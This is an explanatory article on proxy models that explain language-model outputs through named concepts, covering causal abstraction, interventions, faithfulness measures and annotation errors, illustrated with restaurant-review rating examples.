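# Human-readable proxy models for explaining black-box language models

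## Black-box models, proxies and the causal terms needed

A human-readable proxy model is a simple model that stands in for a large language model, called the target model, and computes its output from concepts a person can name and judge. A concept is a property of a text, such as praise for the food in a restaurant review, treated as a variable with a few possible values. If the target model rates restaurant reviews from one to five stars, the proxy first determines whether a review praises the food or complains about the service, then computes the stars from those results. Researchers build proxies to find out what a target model's output depends on, in terms that a doctor or a recruiter could check.

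### Why a fully known model can be a black box

A language model is a neural network. It turns a text into long lists of numbers, transforms them layer by layer using billions of learned numbers called weights, and outputs a probability for each possible next word or label. Anyone who has the weights can repeat the calculation exactly. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) grants that researchers in this sense already have every low-level causal fact about the model, but hardly anyone can use such facts. A 2022 post by the Stanford AI Lab lists questions people ask about a deployed model, such as whether it treats all groups fairly. Walking through the arithmetic doesn't answer them. A model can therefore be a black box even to someone who has all its weights, because they lack a description at the level at which people reason.

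The term also has a more literal use. Customers of a commercial model typically send and receive text, and cannot see the weights or inspect or alter anything between input and output. They can still choose any input and record the output, which is enough for many experiments. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022) compared seven explanation methods and noted how much access each one needs: three required the target model's weights, one required control over its training, and three needed no access to its internals.

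Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) point out an advantage of not needing the weights in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*: a developer can run several models on the same altered texts and rank them, for example by how strongly gender affects their output. But as Geiger and colleagues stress, any method of this kind gives identical explanations for two models that behave identically, even if their internals differ. Inputs and outputs can show what an output depends on, but not how the network organises the computation in between.

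### From text to concepts to output

Write x for a text and M(x) for the target model's output on it. A proxy P then has two steps:

P(x) = h(g(x))

The function g maps the text to a list of concept values, and h maps that list to an output. The S-Learner, one of the methods in the CEBaB comparison, is a simple example. Classifiers label each review for four concepts, and a logistic regression (a weighted sum of the labels, converted into probabilities) predicts the target model's rating from the labels. Abraham and colleagues fit the regression to the target model's ratings rather than to people's, so a good proxy reproduces the target model's mistakes. If the target model gives five stars to a furious review, the proxy should too. To estimate a concept's contribution, one changes its label and recomputes the output of h.

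In such a proxy, a person can read the concept values and the regression weights applied to them, but g, which computes those values, is usually a neural network too and so is not readable.

A local proxy covers one text and its close variants, while a global proxy covers a whole task. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) warn in *Why Should I Trust You?* that a proxy that fits well near one input need not fit well everywhere, because features that matter locally may hardly matter overall, and vice versa. For example, a remark about noise might decide the rating of an otherwise lukewarm review but have little effect across thousands of reviews.

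Human-readable proxy models build on several earlier methods. LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) deletes random words from a text, records the target model's output on each altered copy, and fits a small linear model over the words, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. In one demonstration, LIME showed that a classifier that separated Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94% accuracy relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which are unrelated to either topic. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived an older design in which a network first predicts concepts that people have annotated, such as bone spurs in a knee x-ray, and then predicts the final label from those concepts alone. The readable model in this design is the predictor itself, not a proxy for another model. Also from about 2020, a group around Atticus Geiger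 and Christopher Potts applied causal abstraction to neural networks. This theory defines when a simple causal model predicts the same effects of interventions as a detailed one, and the Stanford AI Lab post uses it to assess whether a high-level model is a "faithful proxy" for a neural one. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), from the same circle, introduced the "causal proxy model", a network trained to match a target model on original texts and on texts in which one concept has changed.

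### The restaurant review as a causal graph

The running example comes from CEBaB. Abraham and colleagues took 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable and paid crowdworkers to rewrite them, changing one aspect of the meal at a time, for a total of 15,089 texts. Other workers labelled food, service, noise and ambiance in each text as positive, negative or unknown (not mentioned), and rated the text from one to five stars. In their toy illustration below, the stars are human ratings.

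| Change | Text | Stars |
|---|---|---|
| None | Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter. | 4 |
| Food to negative | Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter. | 2 |
| Service to positive | Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter. | 5 |
| Service to unknown | Excellent lobster and decor. | 5 |
| Noise to negative | Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter, and noisy. | 3 |

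A causal graph shows which variables directly affect which others, with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. For the reviews, the diner's experience determines the four concepts, and the concepts shape the text. A separate node for the circumstances of writing, such as the author's style, also points to the text. The text determines the target model's rating. A structural causal model adds an equation for each node that gives its value as a function of its direct causes and background noise.

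An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value from outside. The notation do(service = positive) means that service is set to positive regardless of what the evening was like, and the variables it affects change accordingly. Selecting reviews in which service is positive is different, because those reviews also differ from the rest in other ways. For example, well-run restaurants tend to have both good cooks and polite waiters. Good management is a confounder here, a common cause that makes food and service correlate although neither affects the other.

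A proxy can match a target model on most inputs and still respond differently when an input is edited. In an invented example, a target model gives a restaurant review five stars if the food is good and two otherwise, regardless of the service. Food and service are either both good or both bad in 90 of 100 reviews. A proxy that uses only service, giving five stars if it is good and two if it is bad, matches the target model on those 90. If a review in which both were bad is rewritten to make the waiter charming, the proxy's rating rises by three stars while the target model's stays the same. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a simpler version, in which two binary features always agree and a function returns the first. The second feature predicts the output perfectly, but setting it has no effect on the output.

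A mediator is a variable through which one variable affects another. In the hiring data generated for testing explanations in *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), gender influences the assessment of a candidate only through education, work experience and similar attributes. Measuring the total effect of gender requires letting those attributes change with it, while holding them fixed isolates any remaining direct effect. Confounders, by contrast, must be held fixed. The correct rewrite of a text therefore depends on the causal graph. CEBaB's graph has no arrows between concepts, but if one were added from noise to ambiance, because noise can spoil the mood, a rewrite that makes the room quieter would also have to improve the ambiance.

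The ideal rewrite is the counterfactual text, the review that the same diner would have written if one concept had been different and the unrelated circumstances the same. Nobody can observe this text, and Wu and colleagues note that this old problem of causal inference remains even though the network is deterministic and open to full inspection. Only the text is missing, since running the target model once on a rewritten review gives its rating. Researchers therefore approximate the counterfactual by asking a person or another language model to edit the review, or by finding a different review that has the same values for all but one concept. Toker and colleagues instead write the structural causal model themselves and have a language model turn concept values into text. This lets them rerun the process with everything else fixed, but the texts are synthetic.

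With x′ for the counterfactual text, the concept effect for one review is M(x′) − M(x). The average effect of moving a concept C from c to c′ is

E[M(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[M(X) | do(C = c)]

where E stands for the average over texts X. These quantities describe the target model, and they can differ from the corresponding facts about diners. In CEBaB, a change from bad to good service raised the human rating by 0.98 stars on average, while it raised the rating from BERT, a small language model that Abraham and colleagues had trained on the task, by 1.42. For food the two figures nearly coincide, at 1.84 and 1.90. A correct explanation of this BERT model has to report 1.42 for service, however sensible 0.98 might look.

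### Fidelity and faithfulness

The service-only proxy above agreed with its target on 90% of reviews. That figure is its fidelity, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines as the degree to which an explanation model can mimic the original model's decisions. An explanation is faithful if it matches what causes the target model's output. The proxy is completely unfaithful because it attributes the output to service, which does not influence it.

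Faithfulness also differs from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but wrong explanation of how the program reached it. They argue that human opinion cannot test faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation fits the model would not need the explanation. They also expect every simplification to fail on some input, so they want faithfulness measured by degree. No agreed measure has emerged since. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results vary across tasks and models.

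Part of the disagreement comes from people asking different questions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts these questions using a three-rung ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung is association, such as whether reviews that praise the service get more stars. The middle rung is intervention, such as whether changing the service changes the stars on average. The highest rung is the counterfactual, which concerns a single case, such as whether this particular review would have earned another star if the waiter in it had been polite. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next. For example, a correlation between service and stars is equally consistent with service driving the rating and with a confounder driving both. Fidelity on unaltered reviews is evidence of association, so it does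 not justify claims about interventions or counterfactuals.

### Two causal pictures

The word "service" has so far covered two variables. Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, separate the two pictures to which they belong:

- concepts → text → prediction
- text → concepts → prediction

In the first, service is a fact about the evening that affects the rating through what the diner writes. In the second, service is a value that a model extracts from the text. The two can differ when a review is sarcastic. If the waiter was rude and the diner wrote "what a charming man", a model that doesn't detect the sarcasm records the service as positive.

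In medical texts, the causal arrows in the world and in the model can even point in opposite directions. In the disease data of Toker and colleagues, the illness causes the symptoms, which the patient describes in a forum post. Removing a headache does not cure the illness, so in the world the symptom has no effect on the diagnosis. But in each of five target models, rewriting the post without the headache shifted the predicted probabilities of the three possible diseases by a total of between 0.36 and 0.53. Koh and colleagues make the same distinction for arthritis. Overwriting a bottleneck model's value for swelling may change its prediction, although giving a patient a swollen knee would not give them arthritis.

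The second picture needs separate evidence. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues prompt the target model to propose concepts and assign their values, then infer the arrows among the concepts from many rewritten texts. They assume that the text affects the prediction only through the listed concepts, so the graph cannot show an influence that bypasses those concepts. The value a model reports under a separate prompt also may not be one it used when it made the prediction.

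A proxy of the form h(g(x)) belongs to the second picture, but the concept effects it is supposed to reproduce come from the first. When an analyst switches the proxy's service value from negative to positive, neither the actual service nor the review text changes. The switch is informative about the target model only to the extent that the proxy's new output matches the target model's output on the rewritten review. The 90% proxy shows that agreement on the original reviews does not guarantee this match.

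## Which correlations must hold when a concept is changed

Suppose the food is good in half of all restaurant reviews and the service is good in half, and in 90% of reviews both are good or both are bad, because good managers look after both. A hypothetical target model gives four stars if the food is good and two if it isn't, and ignores the service. An analyst builds a proxy that uses only the service quality and predicts the target model's average rating for reviews with that quality of service.

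| Food | Service | Share of reviews | Target model's stars | Proxy's stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 45% | 4 | 3.8 |
| Bad | Bad | 45% | 2 | 2.2 |
| Good | Bad | 5% | 4 | 2.2 |
| Bad | Good | 5% | 2 | 3.8 |

When the service is good, the food is good nine times out of ten, so the proxy predicts 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.8 stars. When the service is bad, it predicts 2.2. The target model's ratings are always one star from their mean of 3, so their variance is 1. The proxy's predictions are always 0.8 stars from the same mean, so their variance is 0.64. The proxy therefore explains 64% of the variance in the ratings without using anything the target model relies on.

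If someone rewrites a review so that the waiter becomes polite and the food is unchanged, the proxy's prediction rises by 1.6 stars, but the true effect is 0.

This suggests a rule. If a concept correlates with the output because it influences it, directly or through a mediator, the correlation must persist when someone intervenes on the concept. If the correlation comes from a confounder, the proxy must not present it as an effect. The rule is sound, but variants of the example show that it needs some care.

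Most correlations combine a concept's own effect with the effects of other concepts that tend to occur with it. For example, a target model might give every restaurant review 2 stars, plus 1.5 for good food and 0.5 for good service, while reviews with good service average 1.7 stars more than the rest. Changing the service in a review to good adds only 0.5 stars. The other 1.2 stars come from the better food at restaurants with good service. A proxy therefore has to get the size of the effect right, as well as whether there is one.

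An effect can also exist without any correlation. For example, a target model might give 3 stars, add 2 for good food and subtract 1.6 for good service. If good service tends to come with better food, the food can exactly offset the penalty, so that the average rating is 3.2 stars whether the service is good or bad. An analyst who looks only for correlations between service and stars would miss the −1.6 effect of service.

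Selection, like confounding, can create misleading correlations. Suppose that food and service are independent, but diners post a review only if at least one of them was good. Every posted review with bad service then has good food, and the original target model gives it 4 stars. Only half of the posted reviews with good service have good food, and the model gives them 3 stars on average. Good service therefore appears to lower the rating by one star, but only because diners who had both bad food and bad service didn't post reviews.

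A correlation that a confounder creates in the training data can also become part of how the target model works. A target model trained on reviews in which food and service usually agree may learn to infer the quality of the food from the service when a review doesn't mention the food. If it gives such reviews 3.8 stars when the service is good and 2.2 when it is bad, then changing the service described in the review changes its rating by 1.6 stars, and the service-only proxy is right about these reviews. Good management explains why the target model learned this inference, but the model now makes it whatever the cause. The causal graph of restaurants doesn't show whether a target model makes such an inference.

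If the food is the only source of confounding, the analyst can calculate the result of an intervention from unaltered reviews:

E[M | do(S = s)] = Σ P(F = f) · E[M | S = s, F = f]

Here M is the target model's rating, S is the service, F is the food, and the sum is over good and bad food. For the original target model, this gives 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 stars for either kind of service. The proxy was wrong because it weighted each kind of food by its frequency among reviews with that service (90% or 10%) instead of among all reviews. The corrected calculation depends on the few reviews where either the food or the service is good and the other is bad. Without them, unaltered reviews would not show how the target model rates good service with bad food.

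### Individual, average, total and direct effects

The average effect of a concept can hide effects that differ from text to text. For example, a target model might add a star for chatty waiters in café reviews and subtract one in reviews of formal restaurants. If the two kinds of review are equally common, the average effect is zero, and a proxy that predicts no effect will match that average while being wrong about every review.

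When a concept acts through a mediator, its total and direct effects can differ. Suppose that a target model gives 2 stars, adds 0.5 if the room is quiet and adds 1 if the ambiance is pleasant. Quiet also helps the ambiance, which is pleasant on 80% of quiet evenings and 30% of noisy ones. The total effect of quiet lets the ambiance respond:

0.5 + 1 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 1 star

The direct effect holds the ambiance fixed and is 0.5 stars. In general, write X_c for the text that results when concept C has the value c, and X_c,z for the text that results when the analyst also holds the mediator at the value z. The two average effects of moving C from c to c′ are

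total: E[M(X_c′)] − E[M(X_c)]

direct: E[M(X_c′,z)] − E[M(X_c,z)]

Testing whether the model reacts to noise itself requires the direct effect, while forecasting how its ratings would shift if restaurants became quieter requires the total effect. A proxy that adds up concept values gives the direct effect when the analyst changes noise and holds ambiance fixed. To give the total effect, it also needs an equation for how ambiance depends on noise. If noise affected the target model's ratings only in pleasant rooms, the direct effect would vary with ambiance, so no single number would describe it.

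### Two routes to the same answer

These formulas concern one concept at a time, but a more general condition covers every change a proxy is supposed to predict. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, asked when a detailed causal model and a coarse one can both validly describe the same system. In their example of a heated gas, one can calculate the new motion of every particle and then work out the temperature and pressure, or reason about temperature and pressure from the start. If the coarse model is valid, both methods give the same answer.

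The comparison needs two translations. The function τ turns a state of the detailed model into a state of the coarse one, and ω turns an intervention on the detailed model into an intervention on the coarse one. Geiger and colleagues write the condition in one line:

τ(Solve(L_i)) = Solve(H_ω(i))

L_i is the detailed model after intervention i, H_ω(i) is the coarse model after the corresponding intervention, and Solve gives the resulting values of all variables. The equation requires that intervening and then translating (left side) give the same result as translating and then intervening (right side), which means that the two operations commute. Rubenstein and colleagues state this condition for probability distributions, and Geiger and colleagues state it for deterministic models such as neural networks.

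For a proxy, the detailed model covers both the writing of the review and the target network that reads it, and τ maps these to the concept values and the rating. Take a review in which food and service are both bad, and a proxy that uses only service. On the first route, someone rewrites the review so that the waiter is polite and runs the target model, which still gives 2 stars. On the second, the analyst sets service to good in the proxy, which predicts 3.8. The proxy fails because the two routes give different ratings.

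Rubenstein and colleagues put two requirements on ω. Every intervention on the coarse model must correspond to at least one on the detailed model, so a proxy may only offer concept changes that some rewrite could carry out. And if one intervention adds to another in the detailed model, its translation must add to the other's translation in the coarse model. For example, if someone rewrites the text about the service and then also the text about the food, the proxy must represent the result as the service change plus a food change. Rubenstein and colleagues give an example that violates this second requirement, in which the second step only adds to the first in the detailed model but contradicts it in the coarse one.

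The condition applies only to a stated set of interventions, so whether two models meet it depends on which interventions are included. Rubenstein and colleagues note that their own examples of exact agreement would fail if they allowed more interventions. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, object that almost any two models meet the condition if the set is small enough. If the only intervention is to do nothing, and only one background situation has nonzero probability, two unrelated models each count as a valid version of the other.

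In another of their examples, X₁ determines X₂ in one model, and the two variables are independent in the other. If the first model allows only interventions on X₁, and the second allows only interventions that set both variables to the same value, the two models always give the same results, even though X₁ affects X₂ only in the first. Similarly, a test set in which every rewrite improves food and service together could not show that the service-only proxy is wrong.

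Beckers and Halpern therefore tighten the definition. In their τ-abstraction, τ determines ω, so the modeller can no longer choose it freely. A rewrite counts as "service set to good" only if the detailed states compatible with it translate into exactly the coarse states where the service is good. The two routes must also agree in every background situation, so the modeller cannot hide a mismatch by choosing convenient probabilities. A strong abstraction also supports every possible intervention on the coarse model.

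The narrowest version, constructive abstraction, sorts the detailed variables into separate groups, each of which determines one coarse variable. The modeller may ignore leftover variables. Beckers and Halpern expected this version to be the most useful in practice, and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls it "perhaps the paradigmatic" notion and describes it as especially useful for AI models.

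But two concepts in a text can depend on the same words. Beckers and Halpern give the example of a 100-by-100 grid of pixels with two coarse variables, the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. The halves share 2,500 pixels, so the upper half can't be entirely black while the left half is entirely white. Likewise, "a magical dinner" praises both food and ambiance, so removing the phrase changes both. Geiger and colleagues extend the theory to coarse variables that draw on overlapping sets of detailed ones. They first re-express the detailed model in new variables, like rotating the axes of a graph, and then intervene on those.

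Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, under some technical conditions, every strong abstraction is also constructive. John Wentworth doubted this in *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, a review of their paper. He later proposed a counterexample in which one variable, the key, scrambles the order of the detailed variables. Each unscrambled variable depends on the key, so the detailed variables don't divide into separate groups. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) also gives strong abstractions that are not constructive. A coarse model can therefore predict the effects of every intervention correctly even if its variables have no separate counterparts in the detailed system.

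Wentworth's own formulation of abstraction starts from predictions at a distance. A summary f(X) of some part X of a system is good enough if it keeps everything in X that bears on some far-away variable Y:

P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X))

Someone who types 4 + 3 into a computer can predict the 7 on the screen without knowing the voltages in the processor, because the voltages affect the screen only through the numbers they encode. The causal version of this idea requires that setting X to any two values with the same summary f(X) gives the same probabilities for Y.

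For a proxy, X is the text, f(X) is the list of concept values and Y is the target model's output. If food and service agreed in every review, service alone would be a perfect summary for prediction, since food would add nothing. It would still fail the causal version, because a review rewritten to have bad service and good food has the same summary as one in which both are bad, but the target model gives the first 4 stars and the second 2. A summary is also adequate only for a particular Y. Four concepts might be enough to predict a star rating but far too few to predict a written reply to the diner.

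### When the two routes only nearly agree

Few useful models meet the condition exactly. Rubenstein and colleagues suggested relaxing it, since a slightly inaccurate model with few variables may be more useful than an accurate but complex one. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) showed how to do this in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*. Their example is a climate model that reduces maps of wind and sea temperature over the Pacific to two coarse variables. One state of the temperature variable corresponds to El Niño, the periodic warming of those waters. The coarse model gives informative but imperfect predictions of how wind affects temperature.

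Beckers and colleagues measure the distance between the end points of the two routes. In the strictest version, they take the largest distance over all allowed interventions and background situations. If that distance is at most α, the coarse model is an α-approximate abstraction, and α = 0 gives the exact condition. For probabilistic models, they either average the distance over background situations or calculate how often it reaches a threshold, in both cases for the worst intervention.

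These measures can give quite different impressions of the same proxy. For the service-only proxy, the errors in stars are as follows.

| Measure | Unaltered reviews | After an intervention on service |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Average error | 0.36 | 1.0 |
| Share of reviews with an error of at least one star | 10% | 50% |

The largest error is the same in both columns because a few unaltered reviews also describe good food and bad service. The other two measures show how much worse the proxy gets when an intervention breaks the link between food and service.

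Researchers also have to choose how to measure the distance. Beckers and colleagues imagine data that include gender and height. A researcher who doesn't care about gender can give errors about it zero weight, while another ignores height, and the two may disagree about which coarse model is better. Geiger and colleagues' definition of approximate agreement similarly leaves open how to score a single mismatch, how often each intervention occurs and which statistic summarises the scores.

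Beckers and colleagues also insist on interventions that change several variables at once, since variables sometimes act together. Suppose a target model gives 4 stars unless food and service are both bad, in which case it gives 2. If a review praises both, changing either one alone doesn't affect the rating. A proxy that always predicts 4 stars therefore passes every single-variable test on this review and fails only when both variables change.

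### Which questions, which explanations, which errors

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper describes similar false findings in research on neural networks and proposes a common framework for explanations. It treats an explanation as a surrogate model, which in the terms used here is a proxy, and asks researchers to specify three things:

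- μ, the questions that the explanation should answer and how much each one counts
- 𝓔, the set of admissible explanations
- D, the measure of error

The quality of an explanation e is then its expected error over the questions q:

L(e) = E[D(true answer to q, answer of e to q)], with q drawn from μ

The commuting condition becomes a special case in which the questions concern interventions and the error has to be zero.

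The best proxy can depend on the questions asked, the set 𝓔 of admissible proxies and the error measure D. Suppose that 𝓔 contains only proxies that read the service alone, and that D is the squared error. If the questions concern unaltered reviews, the best proxy predicts 3.8 and 2.2 stars. If they concern ratings after an intervention on the service, the best proxy predicts 3 stars in both cases, correctly showing that service has no effect on the rating. If 𝓔 also includes proxies that read the food, one of them answers both sets of questions without error.

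The measure of error matters just as much. If we use absolute error instead of squared error, every service-only proxy whose predictions lie between 2 and 4 stars is off by exactly one star on average after an intervention. The proxy that predicts 3.8 and 2.2 then ties with the one that always predicts 3, although they disagree about the effect of service by 1.6 stars. To tell them apart using absolute error, an analyst has to measure the change in rating directly.

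A proxy also has to answer more than one question about effects. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that causal inference often focuses on one quantity, such as the average effect of a treatment, while an explanation of a network usually has to answer many questions. The proxy that always predicts 3 stars is exactly right about the effect of service but gives no useful information about the effect of food.

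*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes that the framework doesn't prevent researchers from picking whichever task favours their explanation, and that no choice is correct for every purpose. It recommends that researchers report their choice so that readers can judge it. Once they have fixed the task, how well each explanation performs is a matter of fact, though several may tie for best, which is a separate problem.

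### When one change can mean several things

The commuting condition assumes that changing a coarse variable has a definite result, but Rubenstein and colleagues describe a case in which it doesn't. Researchers once treated total cholesterol in the blood as a cause of heart disease and tested this by putting patients on different diets. Some trials found that higher cholesterol raised the risk, while others found that it lowered it. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which raises the risk, and HDL, which lowers it. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount, one through LDL and the other through HDL, and have opposite effects on the risk. "Raise total cholesterol" is therefore an ambiguous intervention, because its effect depends on which type rises.

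Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, call the missing requirement the abstract invariance condition. If two detailed states translate into the same coarse state, their consequences must also translate into the same coarse state, given the same background conditions. Total cholesterol violates this condition for heart disease, but the blog post *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* points out that it would be a perfectly good variable for a disease that depended only on the total.

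Variables that work alike can be combined without making a model less accurate. Rubenstein and colleagues prove this for a linear model in which many causes affect many outcomes. A coarse model that keeps only the average cause and the average outcome is exact if every cause has the same summed effect on the outcomes, even if different causes act on different outcomes.

Concepts in reviews can easily violate the condition. Suppose a target model takes off 2 stars for a rude waiter and half a star for a slow one, and a proxy records both as bad service. One editor turns good service into bad by making the waiter rude, and another by making him slow. Both have carried out do(service = bad), but they get effects of −2 and −0.5 stars. The proxy has only one effect for service, so it can't match both.

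One remedy is to split the concept, as medicine split cholesterol into LDL and HDL. Poor service, for example, becomes two variables, rudeness and slowness. But a rude waiter may be curt or insulting, and the target model may treat these differently too. Splitting until no differences remain would produce a set of concepts nearly as detailed as the full text, and a person can't read a proxy with thousands of concepts.

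The alternative is to say how people usually carry out the change. Beckers and colleagues give the example of heating a room to 70°F. In principle, one could superheat one corner and freeze the rest so that the room averages 70°F, but a heater with a fan produces a fairly even temperature. They therefore assign a probability to each way of carrying out a coarse intervention and average the coarse model's error over them.

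Xia and Bareinboim go further and build the probabilities into the coarse model. In their projected abstractions, a coarse intervention stands for a random choice among the detailed interventions it could mean, each chosen with the probability that it normally occurs given the coarse value and the variable's causes. The information the coarse variable leaves out becomes background noise in the coarse model.

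They illustrate this with two insurance companies and three plans, two of which are cheap. The insurer approves 90% of claims under one cheap plan and 10% under the other. The first company sells the better cheap plan four times as often as the worse one, and the second company does the reverse. Switching to "a cheap plan" therefore gives a customer of the first company an approval rate of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and a customer of the second a rate of 0.26.

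In the detailed model, the company affects approval only through the plan. The coarse model also needs an arrow from company to approval, because the company now carries information about which cheap plan the customer has. Xia and Bareinboim prove that leaving out such arrows can lead to false conclusions. They also show how to use a fully known detailed model to construct a coarse one that answers all observational, interventional and counterfactual questions consistently under this reading.

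The same thing can happen in a proxy. Suppose that in cities 80% of complaints about service concern slowness and the rest concern rudeness, while in villages only 20% concern slowness. Bad service then lowers the rating by an average of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8 stars in a city and 1.7 in a village. A proxy whose only information about service is that it was bad also needs the location to get both figures right, even though the target model doesn't use location. A reader of the proxy could easily conclude, wrongly, that the target model rates village restaurants more harshly.

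The two probabilistic approaches also treat ambiguity differently. If rudeness and slowness are equally common, any single figure for the effect has an average error of at least 0.75 stars under the measure of Beckers and colleagues, which indicates that the concept is too coarse. In a projected abstraction, the effect is defined as −1.25 stars, so the error is zero. This definition makes the effect usable but ties the figure to a particular mix of complaints, and Xia and Bareinboim acknowledge that other probabilities could be chosen. A team whose editors choose rude waiters more often will measure a larger effect of service on the same target model than a team whose editors choose slow ones more often.

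Xia and Bareinboim note that researchers can rarely verify the invariance condition, because they seldom have the true detailed model. The condition is easier to check when explaining a language model, because an analyst can have several people make the same concept change to the same review, run the target model on every version and see how far the ratings spread. In CEBaB, better service raised BERT's ratings by 1.42 stars, averaged over the ways crowdworkers happened to describe good and bad service.

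## Choosing the concepts and reading them from a text

The worked examples so far took the list of concepts as given and assumed that the proxy h(g(x)) reads their values correctly. In practice, researchers have to get the concepts from experts, a language model or the target model's internal states. The step g, which assigns each text a value for every concept, also makes mistakes.

### Lists written by people and by language models

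An expert can define a few named variables with agreed values, as Abraham and colleagues did for CEBaB with food, service, noise and ambiance. Nobody has to test whether such concepts are readable, because people wrote them. But fixed lists exclude concepts that are not obvious to a human observer, as Feldhus and Kopf (2025) note in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*. If a target model gave lower ratings to reviews with spelling mistakes, a proxy limited to CEBaB's four concepts could not show it.

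A language model can extend a list of concepts chosen by people. In *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) present a method called C3M that does this. For film reviews, they gave ChatGPT four concepts (acting, storyline, emotional arousal and cinematography) and asked which other features matter in judging whether a film is good. ChatGPT added soundtrack, directing, background setting and editing. For restaurant reviews, they added nine concepts, such as price and waiting time, to CEBaB's four, then dropped three of the nine, including Wi-Fi, because more than 93% of reviews didn't mention them.

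These names are ordinary words, so the researchers can judge their readability at a glance. But the prompt is about films in general rather than a particular target model, so the answer lists what people usually consider important. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues prompt the target model itself, which gets closer to the concepts it uses, though its answer may not match them.

### Reading the concepts

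Human labels usually serve as the reference. Five crowdworkers labelled each CEBaB text. Tan and colleagues had two master's students label the four human concepts in 200 film reviews, and an expert settled disagreements. The students' labels matched with an F1 score of 85.7% (100% is complete agreement), so the reference is somewhat uncertain.

A trained classifier is cheaper once enough labels exist. Tan and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on CEBaB's human labels, and it gave the right value 96.1% of the time, compared with 86.5% for an older type of network. RoBERTa reached 86.7% when trained on only 100 labelled film reviews.

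A prompted model needs hardly any labelled examples. Tan and colleagues showed ChatGPT three, one each for positive, negative and unknown, and asked which of these values a new review had for the concept. The last column below gives the accuracy of always answering with the most common value.

| Concept | ChatGPT's accuracy | Accuracy of the most common value |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 77.9% | 40.8% |
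| Service | 78.7% | 48.2% |
| Ambiance | 69.2% | 65.2% |
| Noise | 77.7% | 78.7% |
| Acting | 73.0% | 38.0% |
| Storyline | 64.0% | 40.0% |
| Emotional arousal | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Cinematography | 66.5% | 59.0% |

For noise, ChatGPT was slightly less accurate than always answering "unknown" would have been. Its accuracy for food was similar but is much more informative. These figures are from 2023, and current models probably do better, but the wording of the task still matters. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), ambiguity in a concept's meaning shifted language models' annotations by 12 to 13 points, and changes in context by 69 to 85 points.

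### How a misread concept spoils the explanation

Suppose the target model gives four stars for good food and two for bad food, ignoring the service, and food and service again agree in 90% of reviews. If g always reads the service correctly but gets the food wrong in a random 10% of reviews, the recorded food value and the service value are equally good clues to the actual food quality, since each matches it 90% of the time. The best possible h then predicts 3.98 stars if both values are good, 3 if only one is, and 2.02 if neither is.

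Switching either value therefore changes the proxy's rating by about 0.98 stars, but the true effects are 2 stars for food and 0 for service. About half of the food's effect appears as an effect of service, even though the mapping h is as good as its inputs allow and the service labels contain no errors. If g misreads the food in only 2% of reviews, the proxy still shows an effect of 0.31 stars for service.

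Statisticians use the term "attenuation" for the shrinking of the misread concept's own effect. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) illustrates it with simulated data in which students' performance depends on how specific their goals are. Random errors in the specificity scores flattened the estimated slope, while a systematic error left it at 0.49, about the same as without errors. Systematic errors don't affect the slope if they shift every score equally, but they can do more damage than random errors if they depend on the text.

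Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, give the general condition. Let X* be the true value of a yes-or-no concept and X̌ the value that g assigns. A regression finds its coefficients by making a certain quantity ψ average to zero. Treating X̌ as if it were X* shifts that average by

E[(X̌ − X*) · (ψ₁ − ψ₀)]

where ψ₁ and ψ₀ are the values of ψ for a text when the concept is present and absent. The expression weights each error by how much it matters to the regression, so accuracy above 90% does not guarantee that the shift is small. For example, if g takes sarcastic praise of the service literally and such reviews mostly get one star, the errors fall on the harshest ratings and can make good service look harmful.

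*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) points out that different language models make different mistakes when annotating data, so the choice of model determines the size and direction of the bias. Two teams that use different models to read the reviews could therefore report different concept effects for the same target model.

One remedy is to have people label a random sample of the texts and use those labels to correct the regression. This requires no assumptions about the AI's errors. For cases where human labels are unavailable, Egami and Shin propose combining at least three imperfect readers. Their method assumes that the readers' errors are independent once one accounts for the true value and measurable features of the text, such as its difficulty. The assumption fails if all three miss the same sarcasm and no measured feature captures it. Both remedies correct estimates over many texts, but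 an explanation of a single review still depends on the labels for that review.

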